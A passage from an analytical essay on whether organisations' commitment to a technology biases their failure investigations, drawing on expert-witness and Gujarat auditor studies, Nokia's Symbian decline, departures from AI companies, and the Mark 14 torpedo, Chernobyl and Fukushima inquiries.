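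Since every expert worked for one side or the other, the experiment cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It also cannot separate the effect of the fee from that of the lawyer's talk. But it shows that experts can lean towards a side that did not choose them. If lawyers also pick sympathetic experts, the gap in real trials could be larger.

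The experts did not recognise the bias in themselves. After the study, the researchers sent them their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to it. Experts in the public sector named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced colleagues. Murrie, quoted in Pacific Standard, said that "everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them." An investigator who sincerely says that nobody influenced the findings may therefore be wrong.

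Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that the researchers were surprised by how easily they found the effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) found no clear effect in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a deliberately ambiguous case of suspected child abuse. Each participant received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and rated how likely the allegation was to be true. Average ratings were low in every group, between 19 and 32 out of 100, and the differences between the sides could have been due to chance.

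The letter did affect which evidence participants described as most important. Otzipka and Volbert scored their selections from −1, if everything favoured the defence, to +1, if everything favoured the alleged victim. Participants working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the victim's lawyer, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Each letter also argued its side's case, so participants may have responded to the arguments rather than to the client. The study had fewer participants than planned, which made a modest effect on the ratings easier to miss. In earlier experiments, Sauerland and colleagues produced a bias with one set of letters, but Arbiyah and colleagues could not produce one with the same letters.

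German courts require such experts to reject every other explanation before they call a statement credible. Otzipka and Volbert suggest that this habit kept the ratings low for every client. If so, a rule about what experts must rule out may limit how much a client can influence their conclusion. An equivalent rule for accident investigators would forbid them to clear a design until they had evidence that it was not involved.

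Half of the participants also used a formal method called the analysis of competing hypotheses. They listed the evidence in a grid, marked whether each item fitted each explanation, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method did not significantly change their ratings or the evidence they stressed. All participants were told to consider alternatives, so the result does not show that listing them is useless. But putting the leaders' design on an official list of possible causes may not be enough if investigators can still decide which evidence matters.

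### The auditors of Gujarat

An outside expert can depend on a client as much as an employee depends on an employer. In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent their results to the state regulator. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so it could look for a more lenient one.

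*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit system produced unreliable information.

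The researchers and the regulator changed the system for two years at 233 plants chosen at random from 473. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom it had to accept. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places in the same way. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

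The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The colleges found that only 41% were.

The auditors' readings differed from the colleges' check readings in one direction, whereas day-to-day changes in pollution would have produced differences in both. The auditors put 73% of their particulate readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all eight pollutants in the comparison, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

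Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the effect did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new arrangement put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

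The plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator penalized plants. It usually threatened a plant with closure or had its power cut off when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but seldom did either for small violations, so an accurate report posed little risk to any but the worst polluters.

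The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of it, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' long records of violations.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would achieve little, because auditors could pocket it or pass some back to the plant. Checks alone would also be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because the pollution auditors reported at these plants jumped when the bonus began. But the researchers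 introduced it for all the assigned auditors at once, so something else at the same time could have caused the jump.

The auditors in Gujarat behaved much like Prendergast's yes-men, who report what the person paying them wants to hear. The remedy worked at least partly because someone could repeat the measurements and compare the results. Failure investigations rarely allow this check. If two teams disagree about whether a company's design or its operators were the root cause of an explosion, nobody can settle the disagreement by taking another sample.

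### The experiment nobody has run

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that an examiner's findings can depend on who chooses, pays and checks the examiner. Murrie and colleagues' experiment extends this to professional judgement, though later studies support it less consistently. The evidence that people judge their own choices leniently is even more mixed. None of these experiments put engineers in a real inquiry under a leader committed to the design.

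Applying the results to a technical bet therefore requires some extrapolation. A leader's commitment would have to influence investigators who did not choose the design and change which cause they name, not just a risk score or a sum of money. The closest parallel is the retired lawyer in Murrie's experiment. He was a stranger who spoke for only 15 minutes, yet the experts' scores still differed. A chief executive who has praised a design for years would presumably have more influence. But engineers can sometimes rebuild a machine and see whether it fails again, while the psychologists had no comparable test for an offender.

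A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could stage a failure, plant its cause, and give engineers the logs and parts to examine. They would tell half of the engineers that leaders had staked the company's future on the design, and the other half that leaders were still comparing several designs. The planted fault would be in the design for some engineers in each half and in the operating procedure for the rest. Researchers would need both versions to tell whether engineers who heard about the bet blamed the design less often whatever the evidence, or examined it more carefully and got both versions right more often.

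If leaders' commitment reduced the share of engineers who correctly blamed a faulty design from 70% to 50%, an experiment with about 190 engineers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more people than Murrie and colleagues recruited with free training and $100 a file, but recruiting that many is possible. But researchers could not ethically threaten the engineers' careers, so they would have to learn about that pressure by asking people who have worked under it.

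## What investigators, managers and departing staff say in interviews

Most of the 108 accident investigators who answered a Swedish questionnaire thought their investigations were free from pressure to follow a specific direction (Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2010, *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*). They worked in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services. However, they thought too few people were available to support investigations, and they spent comparatively little time on recommendations.

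This counts against the claim, but perhaps only slightly. A hospital that gives a patient the wrong dose has seldom staked its future on a design, so most of these investigators probably had no technical bet to protect. The answers also cover only pressure that people notice, and an investigator who never thinks of criticising management will not meet any resistance. The forensic experts in Murrie's experiment did not recognise their own bias either.

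### Causes that nobody can fix

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, asked 22 Swedish investigators to describe their work. Six worked in healthcare, four on road accidents, and three each in rail, shipping, nuclear power and the government's work environment authority. In theory, investigators first identify the causes of an accident and then propose fixes. Hutchinson writes in a summary of the same title that the interviewees believed they worked this way, but their descriptions suggested otherwise.

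The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* (2026), a post on a diving safety trainer's blog, reports that when researchers asked investigators what ended an investigation, the most common answer was reaching a cause with a remedy that was practical at the time. The researchers call these "preventable causes". Other investigators, Hutchinson writes, stopped when they had gone three steps back from the event or had about five fixes. The most common answer fits Rasmussen's observation that people stop at something they know how to fix, but 22 interviews cannot show how often stopping there leaves out a cause.

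Some of the interviewees' reasons concerned what their organisations would accept. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made it harder to examine management's part in an accident. Someone other than the investigator might decide which recommendations to carry out, and some reports backed fixes the organisation was already considering. However, fear of criticising managers was only one of twelve constraints in Hutchinson's summary. Many of the others were mundane, such as a lack of time, money or experience, or difficulty speaking to people outside the investigator's company.

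Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012), in *Olycksutredning och sedan*, give an example from workshops they held with investigators in 2010. On some intercity trains around Stockholm, late passengers jump aboard while the train is moving, and some have died. They can do this because an EU rule requires any door with a handle and an outside step to be unlocked, and the train's staff need both the handle and the step. The operator started closing the doors 30 seconds before departure, but staff still have to pull people into the train or off it. An investigator at the operator who recommended closing the doors earlier without mentioning the rule would have written a practical report that left out a main cause.

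People who receive recommendations can often influence or decide whether they are carried out. Lundberg and colleagues found that recipients objected to the cost, did not want to follow the rules, demanded strong justification or did not consider safety very important. The researchers warn that a balanced investigation can become lopsided if some kinds of remedy are never adopted. An investigator who expects leaders to reject a redesign is in the same position as the adviser in Che and colleagues' model.

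Air traffic investigators have described the problem more directly. *Identifying 'Investigative Blind Spots'* (Woltjer, Lundberg and Josefsson, 2020) reports on workshops at LFV, a Swedish air traffic control provider, about what its investigators regularly left out. Their list included "organisationally uncomfortable recommendations" and, separately, "relationally uncomfortable recommendations". The researchers had shown the investigators cards describing obstacles from earlier studies, so the list partly reflects what the researchers expected to find. But the investigators brainstormed before they saw the cards, and they could rewrite them. LFV's safety managers were interested in the results, which suggests that they were willing to hear about the problem.

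Investigators from outside the organisation leave similar gaps in their reports, so fear of management cannot be the whole explanation. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, studied two years of railway accident reports by national investigation boards in three Scandinavian countries. The boards wrote much more about equipment, physical processes and individuals' actions than about organisations and regulators. Interviews showed that the causes they emphasised typically reflected the investigators' own skills and experience. An engineer on such a board might miss a management decision for the same reason that an engineer inside the railway would.

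### What employees do not tell their bosses

Investigators also depend on what other staff are willing to tell them. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about problems they had not raised with their superiors. About 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important. These issues included the competence of colleagues and bosses, flaws in how the organisation worked, pay, and disagreement with company decisions.

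Employees' most common reason for keeping quiet was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, which could damage relationships they valued. Some feared punishment, and others thought speaking up would make no difference. An engineer who doubts a design the chief executive championed has all of these reasons to keep quiet, because doubting the company's decision also means doubting the chief executive's judgement.

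The 85% figure counts anyone who had ever kept quiet, so it shows that silence is a common experience but not that most concerns go unspoken. If an employee has 50 concerns over several years and a 4% chance of keeping quiet about each, the chance that she keeps quiet at least once is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%.

Staff may stay silent more often where the stakes are higher. ScienceNordic's *Fear of reprisals muzzles Swedish police* describes a Linköping University researcher's interviews with 33 police officers. Most said they did not want to speak up about problems at work because they feared reprisals. Neither study asked about technical bets, but they suggest that investigators willing to report a well-known design fault could still miss it, because the engineers who knew about it might not tell them.

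### Nokia and Symbian

The best-known interview study of how fear affects a technology company is about Nokia, which dominated the mobile phone market until Apple and Google overtook it. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts, to explain the company's decline between 2005 and 2010.

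Nokia's smartphones ran on an operating system called Symbian. In 2008, a year after the first iPhone, Nokia increased its commitment by offering €264 million for the shares it did not already own in Symbian's developer.

According to Vuori and Huy, top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers feared their superiors and each other. Interviewees described executives with bad tempers and staff who worried about losing their jobs or status. When one middle manager suggested that a colleague challenge a top manager's decision, the colleague replied that he did not have the courage because he had a family and small children.

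Nokia's top managers pressed for a phone that could compete with the iPhone but didn't explain how serious the threat was. Middle managers kept bad news about the software to themselves or promised more than they could deliver. Top managers concluded that the company's technology was in better shape than it was. They favoured new handsets for the near future over the slower work of building a better operating system.

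This resembles Prendergast's yes-men more than Bénabou's groupthink, because the middle managers knew about the problems and chose not to report them. Vuori and Huy found that top managers did know Symbian was inferior to Apple's system and that a replacement would take years. They avoided admitting this in public because they did not want to look defeated to investors, suppliers and customers. But they did not know how badly the work was going. The study is therefore good evidence that fear distorts progress reports, but weaker evidence that it stops an organisation from identifying a bad design.

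Stephen Elop, who joined Nokia from Microsoft as chief executive in September 2010, soon blamed Symbian openly. In a memo the following February, he told staff that it had proved uncompetitive in leading markets such as North America. Days later, Nokia announced that it would adopt Microsoft's Windows Phone. Elop had no past commitment to Symbian to defend, but as a former Microsoft executive he was hardly neutral about Windows Phone.

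Other researchers give fear a smaller role. Yves Doz, a colleague of Huy's at the business school INSEAD, argues in *The Strategic Decisions That Caused Nokia's Failure* (2017) that no single explanation is enough. He blames a 2004 reorganisation that set divisions against each other, growing bureaucracy, and a failure to see that phone makers were starting to compete through software platforms and apps instead of individual devices. By 2009, he writes, Nokia was using 57 incompatible versions of its operating system. Braver middle managers might have persuaded the leaders to act sooner, but they would not have made those versions compatible.

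Hindsight and self-interest can also distort how people explain a defeat. The account in which everyone was afraid suits most of the people who gave it, because middle managers can say that they saw the trouble coming and top managers can say that nobody told them. Someone who had mild doubts about Symbian in 2007 may honestly remember having been certain. But middle managers who described hiding bad news were admitting that they had misled their bosses, and people rarely invent that to make themselves look good. Vuori and Huy also interviewed people at several levels, so they could check one group's memories against another's.

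### People who left AI companies

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Explaining his decision in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

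Robinson's main criticism was of what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that "this approach, by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. He pointed to the breach of systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also has an incident report on that breach. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that Robinson wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". A week later he repeated to NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech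 culture*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This doesn't contradict Robinson, who accepts that the company improves its safeguards after problems appear but objects that it relies on discovering them that way.

In the passages that these reports quote, Robinson does not discuss how OpenAI worded causes or risks, or say that anyone removed a cause from a report or told staff to avoid a subject. The reports he led accompanied product launches and were not investigations of failures. His testimony is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's leaders distorted an internal investigation. He might have been reluctant to criticise reports that he led, but that is no reason to assume he had an accusation to make.

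His essay is relevant in a narrower way, because he blames failures on a method that OpenAI's leaders had publicly adopted. His case would support the claim that leaders' commitment distorts investigations if he made the same argument inside the company and managers kept it out of the record, and would count against it if he argued freely for years and the leaders just disagreed. The quoted passages do not show which happened.

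Other former employees have come closer to describing control over what gets written. CNN (2026) reported in February that some people leaving AI companies accused their employers of moving too fast and "downplaying the technology's shortcomings". One of those who left that week, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig, cited deep reservations about the company's advertising strategy, which has little to do with how a company explains failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, meaning AI that can do most things people can. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo was talking about research papers, but a company that lets communications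 staff influence those could also let them influence incident reports.

People who resign in protest are also an unusual sample. They may exaggerate to justify leaving, while colleagues who are content, or who are unhappy but need the job, rarely write essays about their work. Researchers could get a more balanced picture by promising confidentiality to people who investigate incidents at AI companies and asking them the Swedish survey's question about pressure. They should also ask which causes those investigators would never propose, and whether they could show an early draft that named one.

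## State programmes whose first explanation was overturned

When a second inquiry contradicts the first, researchers can compare what each group of investigators knew and whom they answered to, instead of relying on what people remember feeling. The US Navy initially blamed submarine crews for torpedo failures, and the Soviet Union initially blamed operators for the Chernobyl disaster. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant, a private company carrying out national energy policy, blamed a tsunami that it said nobody could have guarded against.

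### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance designed the Mark 14 between the world wars, and it was the standard submarine torpedo when the country entered the war in December 1941. Its most ambitious part was a magnetic exploder, which was meant to detect the disturbance a steel ship makes in the Earth's magnetic field and detonate the torpedo under the keel, where one torpedo can break a ship's back. The Bureau's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, had fired only two live torpedoes with the exploder, in 1926. The first passed under the target without exploding, and the second sank it.

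Captains soon reported torpedoes that passed under ships, exploded early or hit without exploding. According to Defense Media Network, the Bureau blamed the captains, not the torpedo, and this at first stopped the complaints. The suspicion was reasonable, since captains new to combat do miss, and a miss at sea leaves no torpedo to examine.

The Bureau did find one fault early. Its chief had Newport retest the torpedo's depth in February and March 1942, and the station found that it ran four feet too deep, according to a history from the Naval Submarine League. The Bureau's letters suggest it blamed the practice heads Newport used for calibration, which weighed less than real warheads. Crews could correct for a four-foot error without anyone having to question the torpedo's design.

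Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, then tested the torpedoes by having them fired at a fishing net near Albany. In June, the submarine Skipjack fired one set to run at 10 feet, and it cut the net at 25 feet, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. The average error was 11 feet, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. The Bureau rejected the tests, saying Lockwood's crews had balanced the torpedoes wrongly, and suggested that he save his scarce supply. He altered the practice heads to meet this objection and had another submarine, Saury, fire at the net on 18 July. Those torpedoes also ran deep. On 1 August, the Bureau ran its own test and found an error of 10 feet. Newport had put the depth sensor in the tail, where water rushing past lowered the pressure, so the torpedo steered as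 if it were shallower than it was.

Once crews corrected the depth, premature explosions and duds became much more common, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. In April 1943, the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers. Seven would have hit but exploded too soon, and the attack lightly damaged only one carrier. The exploder behaved unpredictably in the Pacific partly because engineers had adjusted it in New England, and the Earth's magnetic field varies from place to place.

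Nearly all the captains who suspected the exploder asked to switch it off, and their superiors refused. Some switched it off anyway. In their patrol reports, they exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had fired so many torpedoes at each one. The refusal therefore made the fleet's records less reliable, and anyone investigating the torpedo would have needed those records.

Lockwood took command of the Pacific Fleet's submarines at Pearl Harbor in early 1943 and lobbied Washington about the exploder. In June, the fleet's commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, ordered his submarine crews to disable it. But Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who now commanded the submarines at Fremantle in Western Australia, kept it in use. Christie had helped to develop the exploder at Newport in the 1920s. He could ignore Nimitz's order because his submarines belonged to General Douglas MacArthur's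 separate command. For about half a year, American crews used the same torpedo under opposite instructions, until Christie's own superior overruled him.

With the magnetic device off, crews depended on a simpler mechanism meant to detonate the torpedo on impact. In July 1943, the submarine Tinosa stopped a huge Japanese tanker with two hits. Its captain, Dan Daspit, then fired nine more torpedoes, one at a time, from nearly ideal positions, and none exploded. He took his last torpedo home for inspection.

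Lockwood's crews fired torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii until one failed to explode, and divers recovered it. His staff also dropped dummy warheads with working exploders onto steel plates. About seven in ten failed when they landed squarely, but far fewer failed at an angle. A square hit slowed the torpedo so violently that the firing pin jammed. Captains had trained to make square hits, so the shot they aimed for was the most likely to fail. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter pin, and by the autumn of 1943 the submarines had a dependable torpedo.

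Each fault had hidden the next, because the contact exploder is never tested when a torpedo passes ten feet under a ship. Correcting the depth did not make the torpedo reliable, and someone determined to defend the weapon could have concluded that depth had never been the problem.

The Mark 14 case meets most of the five conditions for distortion by a technical bet. The Bureau had committed itself to the torpedo long before the war. It had the captains' complaints and Newport's tests, and it blamed the captains or the calibration. Lockwood was also a naval officer, but he answered to the fleet, not the Bureau. Defense Media Network describes the Navy's bureaus as so powerful that even the service's top admiral had no direct authority over them.

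It is harder to show that commitment to the torpedo caused the delay. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, blames the Bureau's reluctance to accept good evidence, but also peacetime economies, excessive secrecy and poor communication between Newport and the fleet. The last three would have slowed the discovery even if nobody at the Bureau had cared whose design it was. Christie is the best evidence that commitment mattered, because he had helped to create the exploder and kept using it after the neighbouring command had given it up. But he was risking his own crews' lives on it, so he presumably believed in it. He may have found the reports against it less credible, as the Göttingen students did after choosing a failing division. Mistakes like these harmed the captains. According to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, some still had marks on their records for the torpedo's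 failures, and the Navy probably lost competent officers.

### The reactor that sped up when operators tried to stop it

The Soviet government committed itself to the RBMK, a water-cooled reactor built around graphite blocks, before any had produced power. A 1966 decree planned 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, 8 of them from RBMKs, but the first unit, at Leningrad, started up only in 1973. For the Chernobyl plant, planners compared three designs and ranked the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries approved a gas-cooled reactor in 1968, then switched to the RBMK nine months later because its equipment was easier to obtain. A Soviet commission recorded this history in 1991, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reprinted its report in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. The commission's chairman, Nikolai Steinberg, told Nuclear Engineering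 International that the government wanted nuclear power to free oil and gas for export. Soviet factories could not make enough pressure vessels for the main alternative to the RBMK.

One of the RBMK reactor's two dangerous weaknesses involved its cooling water, which absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. Steam absorbed fewer, so in some conditions boiling raised the power, which produced still more steam.

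The other weakness was in the rods that operators lowered to stop the reaction. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons. A length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, hung below it. When operators raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the reactor with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When they lowered the rod again, the graphite pushed that water out before the absorbing part arrived, so the reaction near the bottom could speed up before it slowed down. If operators had raised nearly all the rods, pressing the emergency button could do this across much of the reactor at once, which Steinberg compares to a car accelerating when the driver brakes. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

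Soviet engineers had encountered both weaknesses before 1986. On 30 November 1975, a fuel channel broke at the Leningrad plant and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but the designers' ministry then set up a commission that discussed the effect of steam and the need for a faster shutdown, which had little to do with such a defect. Managers at other plants did not learn the real causes.

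In late 1983, engineers starting up reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl measured the effect of the rods. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and said he would limit how many rods operators could raise completely, but nobody changed the operating rules. According to INSAG-7, many people apparently thought that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, so some of the neglect may have been in good faith.

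Those conditions occurred in Chernobyl's fourth reactor on 26 April 1986. The staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down, and they had raised almost all the rods to keep the reactor running at low power. About 36 seconds after the test began, an operator pressed the emergency button. The power surged, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

### Two accounts of Chernobyl

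That August, Soviet scientists presented their explanation to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) calls it "very frank" but also describes it as heavily blaming the reactor's staff. Valery Legasov, who led the delegation, came from the Kurchatov Institute, which had supervised the science behind the RBMK.

The IAEA's advisory group, INSAG, wrote its own report the following week and relied on the Soviet account. In the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, the group blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", combined with reactor features that made them worse. It warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail. The Soviet delegation admitted some design flaws, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl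 Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* covered these admissions before the meeting began. But the delegation did not tell INSAG about the defect in the rods.

Soviet leaders had already heard a fuller account. On 3 July, Boris Shcherbina presented a government commission's findings to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) introduces an English translation of the meeting's working notes, *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (CPSU Politburo, 1986). According to the notes, Shcherbina called the operators' mistakes the main cause, but he also said that the steam effect was twice as strong as the design had predicted and that lowering the rods could at first make it worse. "RBMK reactors are potentially dangerous," he told the meeting. He proposed finishing the six already under construction and building no more.

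The ministry that had designed the reactor resisted, and its first deputy minister, Meshkov, said the RBMK was safe if operators followed the rules. When Mikhail Gorbachev accused him of defending his professional pride, Meshkov replied that he was defending the pride of the nuclear industry. One of the designers, Yemelyanov, had told the commission that a pump or a pipe must have failed, although investigators had found all the pumps in place.

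This internal investigation therefore named the design as a cause in less than ten weeks and in front of the country's leaders, though it ranked the design below the operators. The more serious omission was in the government's account to the rest of the world. According to Steinberg, the Kurchatov Institute had reviewed 13 possible explanations in May and June and confirmed only one, in which the descending rods and the steam effect together caused the surge. The same institute then prepared the report for Vienna. Steinberg assumes that the designers' ministry persuaded the government to hide the cause to save the industry's reputation, but he says he does not know.

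When some foreign engineers tried to reproduce the power surge, they found that the steam effect alone was too weak to match the timing the Soviet scientists had given. They looked for another source of added power and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987, but the Soviet report to the same conference repeated the official explanation.

Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had helped restart its surviving reactors, began re-investigating the accident for the Soviet nuclear regulator in 1990. The design institutes refused to give him the data recorded during the accident, so he got them from the Supreme Court, which held the papers from the criminal investigation. His commission reported in 1991. INSAG's revised account, published in November 1992 after the Soviet Union had dissolved, withdrew or changed several accusations.

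| What INSAG-1 said the operators did wrong | INSAG-7's revised view |
|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed before the accident |
| Switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved this, and it did not affect the accident, but leaving the system off for so long showed a poor attitude to safety |
| Blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Normal procedures required them to block it at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
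| Left too few control rods in the reactor | They did break this rule, but they did not know how much it mattered for safety |

INSAG moved its emphasis towards the reactor's design, and said its first report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed how the control rods worked. It still described critical actions by the operators as "most ill judged", and especially criticised staff for changing the test plan on the spot. It also wrote that nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

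Steinberg may have wanted to protect his former colleagues. The best evidence that this did not distort his conclusions is a second Soviet report in INSAG-7, signed by managers of the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute. Steinberg says its conclusions do not differ in principle from his. Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test and gone to prison for his part in the accident, thought even INSAG-7 was wrong. In Nuclear Engineering International, he disputed its claim that the high flow of cooling water had helped make the reactor unstable.

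The Soviet account in Vienna comes closer than the Mark 14 case to meeting all five conditions. The government had committed itself to the RBMK, its scientists had evidence against the design, and the public explanation left out the control rods. Steinberg's commission worked for a regulator outside the designers' ministry, although both belonged to the same state. Meshkov's remark about pride is evidence of motive, but no published document shows who removed mention of the rods from the Vienna report, or why. By then, Shcherbina had proposed that the country stop building RBMKs. A government that had lost faith in the reactor could still have hidden the flaw to avoid embarrassment, or foreign pressure to close the RBMKs that were supplying its electricity.

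The 1975 Leningrad accident is equally suspicious. Officials at the time blamed a faulty part, and the 1991 commission blamed the reactor's design. But nobody has produced a document explaining why the officials chose their explanation.

### TEPCO changes its mind

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, but the one that hit was more than twice as high.

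TEPCO's technical bet is less definite than a torpedo or a reactor design. Its leaders had invested heavily in nuclear power and assured the public that existing plants were safe. They also relied on one method of estimating tsunamis, from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. In 2008, a trial calculation by TEPCO's staff gave a wave of up to 15.7 metres, but managers did not act on it.

In June 2012, TEPCO published its own investigation of the Fukushima disaster. It blamed a tsunami larger than any it had assumed and defended its earlier estimates as consistent with the knowledge of the time. About two weeks later, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made. It concluded that TEPCO and its regulators had known about the danger and put off dealing with it. It also accused TEPCO of ruling out earthquake damage too quickly, but Japan's new nuclear regulator later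 examined the evidence for such damage and sided with TEPCO on the main points.

On 12 October, TEPCO reversed its position. The news report *Fukushima disaster could have been avoided, nuclear plant operator admits* describes this as the first time the company acknowledged that it could have prevented the disaster. In a statement on reforming its nuclear division, TEPCO (2012) wrote that "the problem was that preparations were not made in advance". It could have given the plant several layers of protection, so that a wave higher than expected would not disable everything, and it could have copied measures from other countries.

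TEPCO also explained why it had done so little after 2002 to prepare for a severe accident. "There was a latent fear that plant shutdown would be required" until new measures were in place, it wrote, in a passage that DW's *Fukushima report faults TEPCO* (2012) also quoted. Managers worried that admitting the need for such measures would help people who sued the company, alarm residents near its plants and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. They had similar fears about publishing tsunami studies, and the risk committee discussed tsunamis only as a threat to the company's licences.

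Some of the other reasons in the statement were more ordinary. Tsunami records covered only a few centuries, the departments did not share what they knew, and staff spent too much time on paperwork. The engineer who assessed tsunamis did not realise that a wave higher than the site would lead directly to a severe accident, and the manager responsible for equipment did not check his figures. These failures could have left the plant unprotected even if nobody had feared a shutdown.

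Over the summer, the government had taken control of TEPCO, and Naomi Hirose had become its president. In September, according to TEPCO's *Framework for the Nuclear Reform* (2012), the company set up a committee to monitor its reforms and a task force to carry them out. The committee included Dale Klein, a former head of the American nuclear regulator, but Hirose led the task force himself, as Eco-Business' *TEPCO established in-house groups for nuclear reform* reported. The October statement therefore still came from an internal investigation, but one that outsiders were now monitoring.

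The new leaders had their own reasons to confess, as they wanted to restart TEPCO's other large nuclear plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and the statement describes safety work there. Most of the remedies concerned leadership, training, equipment and communication, and all assumed that TEPCO would keep running reactors. A follow-up analysis that TEPCO gave the committee in December again covered poor preparation for tsunamis, severe accidents and emergencies. In Argyris's terms, TEPCO questioned much more in October than in June, but it still did not ask whether it should be in the nuclear business.

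TEPCO's statement is the clearest admission of motive in any of these cases, but it explains why the company did not prepare for the tsunami, not why the investigators who reported in June defended those preparations. The investigators may have shared the company's fear of lawsuits, but that fear is not evidence of commitment to a technical bet. Fukushima therefore fails the fifth condition, and it may not meet the first because the bet is vague.

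### Why the explanations changed

The three organisations changed their accounts at very different speeds and under very different pressures.

| | Mark 14, depth fault | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first account to second | Months | About six years | Less than four months |
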